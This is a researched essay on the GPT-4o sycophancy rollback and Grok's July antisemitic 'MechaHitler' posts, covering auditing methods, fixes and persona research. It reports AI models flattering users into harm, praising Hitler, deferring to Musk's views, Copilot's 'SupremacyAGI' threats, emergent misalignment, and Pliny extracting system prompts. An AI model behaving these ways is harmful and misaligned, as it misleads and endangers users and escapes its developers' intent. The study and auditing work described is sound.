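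Joke prompts like these made good tests because the person typing already knew the idea was bad. Someone with a sincere but equally bad plan would have found it harder to recognise the praise as a fault. Some of the more worrying examples were tests too. VentureBeat (2025) describes a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and was praised for their clarity and self-trust, and another who reported an "open endorsement" of terrorism-related ideas. However, the Reddit user who said ChatGPT had applauded them for stopping their medication presented it as a real decision. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, warned that training models to please people at the expense of honesty was dangerous.

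HH had done well in its A/B test shortly before. One reason the public reaction differed from the test result is that an A/B test averages over all its users, whereas a few people with striking screenshots can start a public scandal. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said afterwards that some users had enjoyed the model's outgoing, emoji-filled manner, according to VentureBeat. The people who complained may therefore not have been typical users, but they were right about the fault.

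Another likely reason is that users could now check each other's claims. Suppose 1% of users have a new version during a test. Someone who sees a strange screenshot from it and tries the same prompt has a 1 in 100 chance of having that version, so they will probably get an ordinary answer. Once everyone has the new version, anyone who tries the prompt can get a similar reply and post it.

OpenAI says it spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that by Sunday the model clearly wasn't meeting expectations. It does not say what those signals were. If they were mostly thumbs-up clicks and return visits, they would probably have looked as good as they had in the A/B test. Public complaints may therefore have been the main signal, though OpenAI's account doesn't separate them from its own data. BusinessGhana's *Why ChatGPT became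 too sycophantic* reports that Altman acknowledged the problem on X on Sunday and promised fixes "ASAP". Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the company decided to withdraw HH the same day.

The flattery was also unusually crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wrote that people were talking about it because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". His explanation has some support. Altman later counted GG among the overly sycophantic versions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no comparable backlash against GG in the month before HH replaced it.

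### From Musk's announcement to the posts of 8 July

On Friday 4 July, Musk posted that Grok's users should notice a difference. By the end of Saturday they had noticed several changes. Grok said that cuts to the weather services, which it attributed to Musk and Trump, had contributed to the deaths in the Texas floods, and it repeated the antisemitic trope about Hollywood. On Sunday the technology news site Gizmodo reported on the bot's strange behaviour, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*.

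xAI added the lines about media bias and "politically incorrect" claims to its public prompt file at 7:01 p.m. Eastern that day. The Verge quoted them in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, along with another new line telling the bot never to mention these instructions unless directly asked. The Verge cautioned that xAI might have made other changes privately.

According to xAI, a hidden change followed at about 2 a.m. Eastern on Tuesday 8 July, when the old instructions returned. At 10:53 a.m., Fortune published the article by Quiroz-Gutierrez about users who had noticed Grok moving to the right. In one reply, Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Lucas Hansen of CivAI attributed the shift to the new lines in the public prompt. The article doesn't mention Hitler. Outsiders had noticed a real change and found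 a plausible cause, but they couldn't see the instructions that xAI later blamed for the worst replies.

Both critics and admirers of Grok's replies helped spread the news. Andrew Torba of Gab wrote "Incredible things are happening", while other users challenged Grok to explain itself. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that users and the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, complained about the posts. Some users noticed tirades in other languages. NPR cites Reuters reports that Turkey blocked some access to Grok and that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

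xAI's two statements leave it unclear how the company found out. On Tuesday night, it wrote that it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked "millions of users on X" for helping it identify problems quickly, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). At the end of the week, in the statement that Engadget quotes, it said that it had "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and immediately begun investigating. Both could be true if staff looked at the bot's replies after users complained. After the May incident, xAI had promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, but it has not said whether that team raised the alarm in July.

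### Why private flattery is harder to detect

Many people besides the user who asked for it read the "Steinberg" reply, including some who recognised the phrase about surnames as antisemitic. They could complain even if they had never used Grok and the user was pleased with the answer. Public posts also leave a record until someone deletes them, so eWeek could compare Grok's July claims about Jewish executives with its June reply calling such claims antisemitic.

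Usually only one person reads a flattering ChatGPT reply, and that person may like it. People who take it for objective advice, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did, have no reason to report it or post a screenshot. They also can't see what ChatGPT would have told someone with the opposite opinion.

The serious cases therefore took much longer to come to light. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November 2025 that The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine had been hospitalised and three had died. The chatbot told an accountant that he lived in a computer simulation, and a corporate recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The article covers several versions of ChatGPT, and HH was available for only a few days, so these cases can't all be attributed to the April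 update.

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT had made worse, but it shows that searching conversations could reveal people who might be at risk but had never complained.

### How a rare fault gets past a test

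Small samples also make rare faults hard to find. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model gives one bad reply in every 10,000, and that testers recognise a bad reply whenever they see one. The chance that a test of n replies contains none is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Replies checked | Bad replies expected | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
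| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost zero |

If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 replies, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time, and testers would need around 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A million live replies would contain about 100 examples. Real faults can be this rare. Miller of Fox News quotes an AI company's statement that fewer than 0.01% of its responses show detectable political bias.

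Even after a fault goes live, someone has to see it and report it. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is bad. Readers report one in ten bad public replies, but people who receive bad private replies report only one in 1,000 because most of them are pleased. A million public replies would then produce about ten reports. A million private replies would have a 90% chance of producing none, so the company could easily learn no more from them than from its test.

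ChatGPT's large number of users makes up for some of this. OpenAI said 500 million people used it each week. If each of them received just one reply a week, 50,000 of those replies would be bad and, at the same reporting rate, users would report about 50. Staff would still have to find those 50 reports among all their other messages and recognise what they had in common.

The calculation applies better to the dangerous replies than to HH's everyday flattery, which was so common that users could find it whenever they tried. OpenAI's tests could have caught the flattery with a few hundred prompts if those tests had measured it. For rarer faults, testers can choose prompts more likely to provoke them, such as the hostile threads for Grok.

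OpenAI similarly concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps reveal subtle changes in tone. However, relying on live use means some users receive bad replies before the problem is found.

### Comparing prompts and repeating questions

Outsiders can look for changes in a model's instructions or its answers, and some did so during both incidents. In April, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked GPT-4o into revealing its system prompt before and after the rollback. Fortune (2025) reports that the earlier prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". This resembles the instruction about tone that xAI blamed in July. Comparing prompts can reveal edits to the instructions but not changes to the weights, which were OpenAI's main explanation for the flattery.

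Asking the model the same question twice can reveal either kind of change. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", as NPR Illinois (2025) reports. Musk's promise makes it unlikely that the answer changed by chance. Usually, one pair of answers is weak evidence of a change, because a model can answer the same question differently each time even if the developer has changed nothing.

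The New York Times did this more systematically by testing Grok with successive published prompts. The Times's 41 political questions came from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder. By replaying old prompts, the reporters could reconstruct Grok's earlier behaviour without having asked the questions at the time. NPR Illinois says the study covered thousands of answers.

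By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). With 41 questions, that means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, leaving at most about six unchanged. A single average score would have hidden much of this movement because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

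The test depended on xAI publishing its prompts, which an outsider can paste into a new request even after they have been replaced. The same method would not have been enough to study HH after the rollback, because an outsider can't bring back weights that a developer has withdrawn.

### A statistical test for changes in a model's answers

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to tell a real change from ordinary variation. They adapted a method that Levin and colleagues had designed to detect whether two chatbots use the same system prompt. It needs only the model's answers:

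1. Choose a fixed set of questions on a sensitive subject. Ask each one several times and save the answers.
2. Ask the same questions the same number of times at a later date.
3. Use software to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Average the embeddings from each date and calculate how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, mix the answers from both dates and deal them at random into two new groups. Calculate the similarity again, and repeat many times.
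5. Count how often the random groups are at least as different as the real ones. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, report a change.

Shuffling shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. Suppose an auditor shuffles the answers 1,000 times and only three shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one. The p-value is 3/1,000, or 0.003, so the auditor reports a change.

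Kröger and Barkett tried this on pairs of system prompts. In one experiment, the altered prompt gave the model a religious outlook. In another, it told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention the belief, and the researchers asked only general political questions. They also compared Grok 4's published prompt with a version they had edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

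| Experiment and model | Changes detected | False alarms when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Religion, GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion, Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory, GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory, Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Published prompt, Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

All 37 detections on Grok 4 involved the same edit, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The researchers could not test the prompt behind Grok's "white genocide" replies in May because xAI had never published it. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, because an auditor using a 5% threshold has about an even chance of seeing none in 13 comparisons where nothing had changed.

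At that threshold, an auditor who ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed, and would need a stricter threshold or a repeat test to confirm each alarm. The method is also very sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could produce a detectable difference.

The test would probably have flagged HH, because retraining usually changes how a model words its answers. But it might have flagged a harmless update just as readily, and someone would still have had to read the answers to find the flattery. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to prompts, so their results don't show how well the method handles retraining.

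The auditor would probably have found nothing unusual in Grok's private app or API, because xAI says the July fault affected only the bot on X. Even on X, the auditor would have needed to try hostile threads as well as neutral questions.

### An audit that varies the user

A fixed list of questions also can't show whether a model changes its answers to suit different people, which is the main concern with sycophancy. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested this with scripted users who differed only in their political views. For the questions about abortion, each user revealed their views during a conversation, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. AI judges scored the model's position, if it took one, from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and recorded refusals separately.

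Timoneda used these scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July 2026, with 50 conversations for each type of user. When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with whoever was asking. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer shifted towards liberal users, and its average scores for them were between 3.9 and 4.7. It still shifted towards conservatives, averaging 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong ones.

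An overall average would have hidden most of this. If refusals count as neutral answers with a score of 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72. Both models refused often, so the scores for some groups rest on few answers. For example, Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice. Timoneda also did not preregister the February test, and only one AI judge scored this comparison, while the main study used two.

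The comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations. Grok 3 was no longer available by the July test, so nobody could collect more answers from it or try a different script. The results show that Grok's behaviour changed between the releases, but outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change or whether it was a side effect of other training decisions.

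## How quickly each change was reversed, and what was restored

xAI stopped Grok's antisemitic replies about 16 hours after the code update it blamed for them. OpenAI took about three days to tone down ChatGPT's flattery and another day or two to withdraw the new model. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account of 2 May and xAI's of 12 July. The times for Grok are Pacific time.

| | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | @grok bot on X |
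|---|---|---|
| Change went live | 24 April, reaching all users on 25 April | About 11 p.m. on 7 July |
| Company recognised a problem | By 27 April | Morning of 8 July |
| First remedy | New system prompt, late on 27 April | Bot disabled, about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July |
| Fuller remedy | Rollback from 28 April, taking about 24 hours | Old instructions deleted and the bot's code reworked by 12 July |
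| Public explanation | 29 April, with more detail on 2 May | 12 July |

Both companies acted within a day of when they say they recognised the fault, so they differed mainly in how long they took to recognise it. OpenAI may have recognised it earlier than it says. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) includes a report from Saturday 26 April in which Sam Altman admitted that the new version "glazes too much", slang for overpraising people, and promised a fix. OpenAI changed the prompt late the next day. However, Altman may have seen the flattery on Saturday as an annoyance that could wait.

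### The prompt patch

Editing the system prompt was the fastest fix available to OpenAI. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, announced the edit on X, calling it a "first fix" and an "antidote" to the system message he blamed for the sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish either prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) uses copies that Pliny the Liberator extracted. The new prompt replaced the request to match the user's "vibe" with "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." It also instructed the model to maintain professionalism and "grounded honesty".

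OpenAI confirmed that the deleted line about matching the user's "vibe" did not cause the sycophancy, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt since long before the April update. Many readers had taken the change as proof that the line was the cause, because it sounds like a request for flattery, OpenAI had just deleted it, and McLaughlin had blamed a system message. Willison also described the old text as the prompt that caused the sycophancy, but later added a correction.

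An old line alone can't explain why ChatGPT changed in the last week of April, but it could have made things worse when combined with the new weights.

The patch had a more basic limit: it left the trained behaviour in place, as Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out at the time, according to The Decoder. An instruction can still reduce sycophancy. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, telling the model to put accuracy first more than halved one kind of sycophancy but did not end it, and their model, unlike GPT-4o, had not just been trained on users' thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI said only that its patch was meant to reduce "much of the negative impact". It began replacing the model the next day, which suggests it did not expect the patch to be enough.

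### The rollback

A rollback removes a trained behaviour by replacing the weights that contain it. OpenAI still had GG, the late-March version of GPT-4o, so it did not need to train a new model, but it had to move an enormous number of conversations to GG while people were using them. OpenAI says the full rollback took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

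OpenAI restored the old version for free users first, overnight into Tuesday 29 April, and Altman said paying users would follow later that day. For some hours, paying users still had HH, the April update, with the patched system prompt.

The rollback also removed the update's other changes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had said that HH, the updated version, was better at mathematics, science and engineering. Those gains were in the same weights as the flattery, so keeping them while reducing the flattery would have required training another version, which would have taken far longer than a day.

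### What OpenAI went back to

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back no further than GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG, which they report was also sycophantic, became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI told users they now had an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". That version may well have been more balanced than HH, the update it replaced, but OpenAI did not mention that it was also sycophantic, to a lesser degree.

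Altman had come closer to admitting this when he referred that weekend to "the last couple of" updates. Some users had noticed too. CTV News quotes one who complained in late March that ChatGPT used to answer "neutrally and cold", but informatively, and now talked "like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids". GG came out at about that time, but the complaint alone isn't enough to tell which version this user had.

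It is much harder to establish how sycophantic GG was. OpenAI has published no scores for it, and most outside tests after the rollback were small or late. When a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, it replied that in the literal sense "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". This is somewhat reassuring, but one direct question is an easier test than a long conversation, and the user who said GPT-4o had called them a divine messenger had been talking to it for an hour. CNN also had no answer from HH to the same question for comparison.

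In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued that the company should certainly have had tests for sycophancy. He also wanted to know what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the model people were now using would pass. If a test would not have distinguished HH from a sound model, a good score on it after the rollback is no evidence of a repair.

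Nearly three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law was still asking what testing OpenAI had done to verify its corrections. It wrote in a brief that the company had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged any independent check. It also cited Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, who said that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

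Later evidence suggests that GPT-4o stayed fairly sycophantic after the rollback. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit that compared it with GPT-5, which replaced it as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. In the chat interface, GPT-4o flattered more and pushed back less than GPT-5, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The audit is only indirect evidence about the version that the rollback restored, because it took place months later and OpenAI may have altered GPT-4o in between.

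Users' memories are even less reliable evidence. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who thought the April release of GPT-4o was objective and the versions after May were overly agreeable, which is the reverse of the usual account. The user may have had the dates wrong, used GG in April, or asked questions that didn't invite praise. In any case, the complaint is about versions people used after OpenAI had withdrawn HH.

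Only OpenAI can now compare GG and HH directly. Developers could once reach ChatGPT's current version of GPT-4o through a pointer called chatgpt-4o-latest, which moved with every update. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI removed the pointer in February 2026, the month it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and the most recent fixed copy available dates from November 2024. That copy predates both GG and HH.

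### Switching Grok off and deleting its posts

xAI was able to act faster partly because it did not repair the bot before stopping the harm. An engineer can switch a bot off without knowing what is wrong with it. xAI disabled @grok on the afternoon of 8 July, citing "increased abusive usage", and could then look for the faulty instructions while the bot was silent.

Switching Grok off on X also caused fairly little disruption. People lost a way to get posts checked or explained there, but the private Grok app and xAI's other services carried on. OpenAI had no equivalent option, because turning off GPT-4o to stop it flattering people would have taken away ChatGPT's default model. A switch-off makes most sense when each hour of operation does public damage and people can manage without the product for a few days.

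Disabling the bot did not remove its existing posts, so xAI also deleted posts. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the company said it was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". A post can be deleted in seconds once someone finds it, but the bot had been answering people in many threads and several languages. By then, users had also taken screenshots. The Independent's *What you need to know about Grok and the controversies surrounding it* was still describing the praise for Hitler from such screenshots in January 2026.

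In the same statement, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This sounds like a filter that checks each draft reply and blocks hateful ones before they are posted, though xAI did not explain how it worked. A filter can be added quickly and works whatever the cause of the fault, but it can only block hate speech it recognises. It would probably catch praise for Hitler more reliably than a coded phrase such as "every damn time".

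xAI also wrote in that statement that users' reports helped it "update the model where training could be improved". By 12 July it was saying that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying model. The earlier wording may have been stock language that the company used before it had a diagnosis.

### What xAI restored

xAI fixed Grok by deleting the block of old instructions. Replaying the threads that had triggered the bad replies was a good test of whether the known fault was gone, but it couldn't show how Grok would respond to threads nobody had anticipated.

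xAI brought the bot back on X that weekend in a changed version rather than restoring an earlier one. It said it had "refactored the entire system", meaning it had reorganised the code, and promised to publish a new system prompt. According to Engadget, some users complained that xAI had lobotomised the bot and called for the return of "MechaHitler". The bot replied that MechaHitler was "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated".

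xAI did not restore the published prompt's early-July wording either. The line telling the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims disappeared from GitHub on the evening of Tuesday 8 July, according to a Verge report republished by TechYes. Neumann and colleagues date the deletion to 9 July, probably because of a time-zone difference. They record that on 12 July xAI added a similar permission, saying the bot's response "can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated", and a sentence telling it not to be afraid of making "fair and rational criticisms".

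The instructions for Grok 4, the new model that xAI launched on 9 July, also permitted politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found the permission there on 11 July, three days after xAI had removed it from the older model. xAI tightened the wording in a revised prompt, quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*, which required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" for such claims. The line about biased media now covered X users as well, a sensible addition after the bot had apparently treated a troll account as genuine. The prompt also let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a particular format, which is relevant to the question that Grok had answered with Hitler's name.

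xAI therefore removed the instructions it blamed and kept, with more conditions attached, the one that most outsiders had blamed. If its ablations were right, this was consistent. The public had only the company's word for the ablations.

### Grok 4's surname and Musk's opinions

Within days, Grok 4 was calling itself MechaHitler, this time without provocation. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), asking Grok for its surname was enough to trigger a web search that led it to the viral posts.

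None of the previous week's remedies could have prevented this. The old instructions were gone, and Grok 4 was a newer model than the one whose replies had gone viral. But xAI could delete only its own bot's posts, and by then the web was full of other people's posts and articles about them, where Grok could read about itself. Even the repaired bot had repeated the name while disowning it.

Users also found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas. The Decoder describes similar searches for questions on abortion, US immigration and the First Amendment. Grok 4 did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango. When Willison asked whom "one" should support,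 instead of whom "you" support, the model gave a longer answer with a range of sources and tables of arguments for and against.

Grok 4's prompt asked for sources that represented all sides and did not tell it to consult Musk. xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's earlier guess. It said that when someone asked the model what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4 and xAI had built it. The model then looked for what xAI or Musk had said, to match the company's position.

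xAI dealt with both faults by editing prompts, in stages:

- By 13 July, a note in the prompt explained that taking preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". It added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".
- On 15 July came the line about "independent analysis", which also told the model not to rely on the stated beliefs of "past Grok".
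- For questions about Grok's own identity or preferences, another edit told it that outside sources "cannot be trusted" and that it should avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because users could still get round the rule by requesting a search.

In its note about a fix to the model, xAI admitted unusually plainly that the prompt edit was a stopgap. OpenAI had also used a prompt edit as a stopgap on the night of 27 April, but it had an older set of weights ready to load the next morning. xAI had only just launched Grok 4 as its best model and chose to keep it running on new instructions.

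Neumann and colleagues record that on 15 July xAI also deleted a line that gave Grok a "fantastic sense of dry humor", permitted vulgarity and told it to "never parrot the crap from context". The line looks like a reaction to the events of 8 July, and its last part is almost the opposite of the old instruction to reflect the tone of a post. xAI did not say why it dropped the line, or whether it had tested Grok without it. Over eight days, xAI deleted a permission, restored it in different words, and added and removed rules about how far Grok should trust what it reads. Each edit took effect quickly, but any of them could have had side effects that took longer to find.

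### Turkey and Poland

Two governments intervened on 9 July, but xAI had already disabled the bot at 1:13 a.m. Ankara time that day.

Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content after the authorities said it had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation. The block was Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool, and Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) calls it the first official censorship of Grok anywhere.

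The Turkish news site bianet distinguishes two orders. One, from Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, covered 50 posts. bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that X removed some of them and hid others from users in Turkey. The authorities never enforced the other order, which was against Grok itself. A likely reason, according to an earlier bianet report, is that Grok was so closely built into X that it was unclear whether anyone could block it without blocking the whole platform. Later accounts often describe a ban on Grok, which overstates the effect of the orders.

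A Turkish court tried again in September with an order against the @grok account, citing national security and public order. Nazli (2025) reported in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* that this order too had yet to take effect on 11 September, and the account was still visible in Turkey. Even if X had complied, people there would only have lost the ability to tag the chatbot in a post, and could still have used the version built into the platform.

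Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and minister for digital affairs, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports that he asked the Commission to investigate a possible breach of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms must handle illegal content and other risks. He also warned that Poland could ban X, according to *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*, from the Polish news agency PAP.

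The Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026, more than six months later. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), says the inquiry will assess whether X properly judged and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform in the EU. The DSA requires X to do this, as Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. By then there was a newer scandal over people using Grok on a large scale to make sexualised images of women and children.

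Gawkowski said the Commission had acted at Poland's request. In the remarks PAP reported, he talked about "millions of sexualised images" and did not mention the antisemitic posts or his letter of the previous July.

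## Whether the models' values changed

Both companies used the word "values" when explaining what had gone wrong. OpenAI wrote that it gave significant weight to "aligning model values with people's welfare", and xAI wrote that the old instructions had steered the @grok bot to ignore its "core values". Three days later, as Willison records, xAI added a line to Grok 4's prompt telling it to trust its "own knowledge and values". Neither company defined a model's values, and whether they changed depends on the definition.

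| View | What a value is | GPT-4o in April | @grok bot in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights view | A tendency stored in the weights | Changed | Unchanged |
| Character view | A trait of whichever character the model is playing | The usual character changed | A different character came out |
| System view | How the whole deployed product behaves | Changed | Changed |

Several experiments help decide between these views, but nobody ran them on the two live systems. The researchers used either other models or versions of GPT-4o they had trained themselves, so their results show what can happen in models of this kind but don't establish what happened in April or July.

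### The weights view

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) has a formula that helps separate the two incidents. In it, E(θ; c, x) is the strength of a trait in a model's answers, measured as an average score over many answers. θ is the weights, c is the system prompt, and x is the situation, such as the user's question. OpenAI changed θ in April. By xAI's account, its July update changed c but not θ.

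If values are tendencies stored in a model's weights, Grok's did not change on 8 July, although xAI said the update made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*). GPT-4o's values did change by that definition. The prompt line about matching the user's "vibe" was reportedly old, but GPT-4o behaved very differently under it once OpenAI loaded new weights.

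Neither comparison fully isolates one cause, because xAI may also have changed Grok's model and a faulty system message may have contributed to ChatGPT's flattery. OpenAI's emergency patch also changed only the system prompt, and the company expected it to reduce much of the harm. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to refine both "core training techniques and system prompts", which suggests it did not think the weights alone determined how much ChatGPT flattered people.

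The weights view also makes Grok's values sound better than they may have been. If the same weights produced mostly ordinary answers on Monday and recommended Hitler on Tuesday, they had been capable of both all along. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* says a combination of causes, including the training data, was more likely than a single faulty prompt.

Grok also did poorly on tests after xAI deleted the old instructions. In July 2025, CNN correspondent Hadas Gold tried to get antisemitic remarks from Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. She got Grok to adopt a "white nationalist tone", though Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* says this took some effort. In early 2026, the Anti-Defamation League ranked Grok last of six models for handling antisemitic and extremist content, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's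 Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*. These results are only weak evidence about the July version of Grok, because xAI released newer models after the episode.

### The character view

A model has to imitate many kinds of people to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model therefore learns from bulk text to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users normally talk to. On this theory, it may be a mistake to ascribe values to the network itself, but it is reasonable to discuss the Assistant's values, as a reader might discuss those of a character in a novel.

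A message can bring out a different character in a model without further training. In February 2024, a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that they didn't like its new name, SupremacyAGI, or being legally required to worship it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reports that Copilot typically replied that it was SupremacyAGI and the user's master, and threatened people who pushed back.

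Training can also change the character, sometimes much more broadly than the training data would suggest. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

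Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write the answers in the training data. Someone who slips security holes into another person's program is more likely to be malicious than a competent, ethical assistant. Training on that code therefore makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in other ways.

### Looking for the character inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched GPT-4o for such a character. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. They fine-tuned some copies of GPT-4o on the correct answers and others on the incorrect ones, then asked every copy the same 44 test questions. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When asked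 for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result from reinforcement learning, which is closer to what OpenAI did in April. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in a few fields, it became broadly misaligned. A reward is only a score, so it contains far less information than a set of written answers. The researchers suggest it was enough because the model already had some representation of a misaligned character.

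They looked for that representation in four steps:

1. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. It gave them 2.1 million features.
3. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
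4. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted the most effective ones from the misaligned copies to see whether that cured it. Researchers call this steering.

The researchers named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although answers to the 44 questions showed no misalignment at that level. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the training answers were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

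Other teams have found much the same in models with public weights. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four such models and could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned by steering a single feature. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a persona direction that causes emergent misalignment in the Qwen2.5 models.

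Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are more directly relevant to flattery. Each is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026) gives the trait definitions that researchers use to find these vectors. A sycophantic model "prioritizes user satisfaction by emphasizing praise and agreement", and an evil model actively seeks to harm people out of malice and hatred. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises Anthropic's main result, which is that these vectors track and control changes in a trait whether the changes come from prompting or from fine-tuning.

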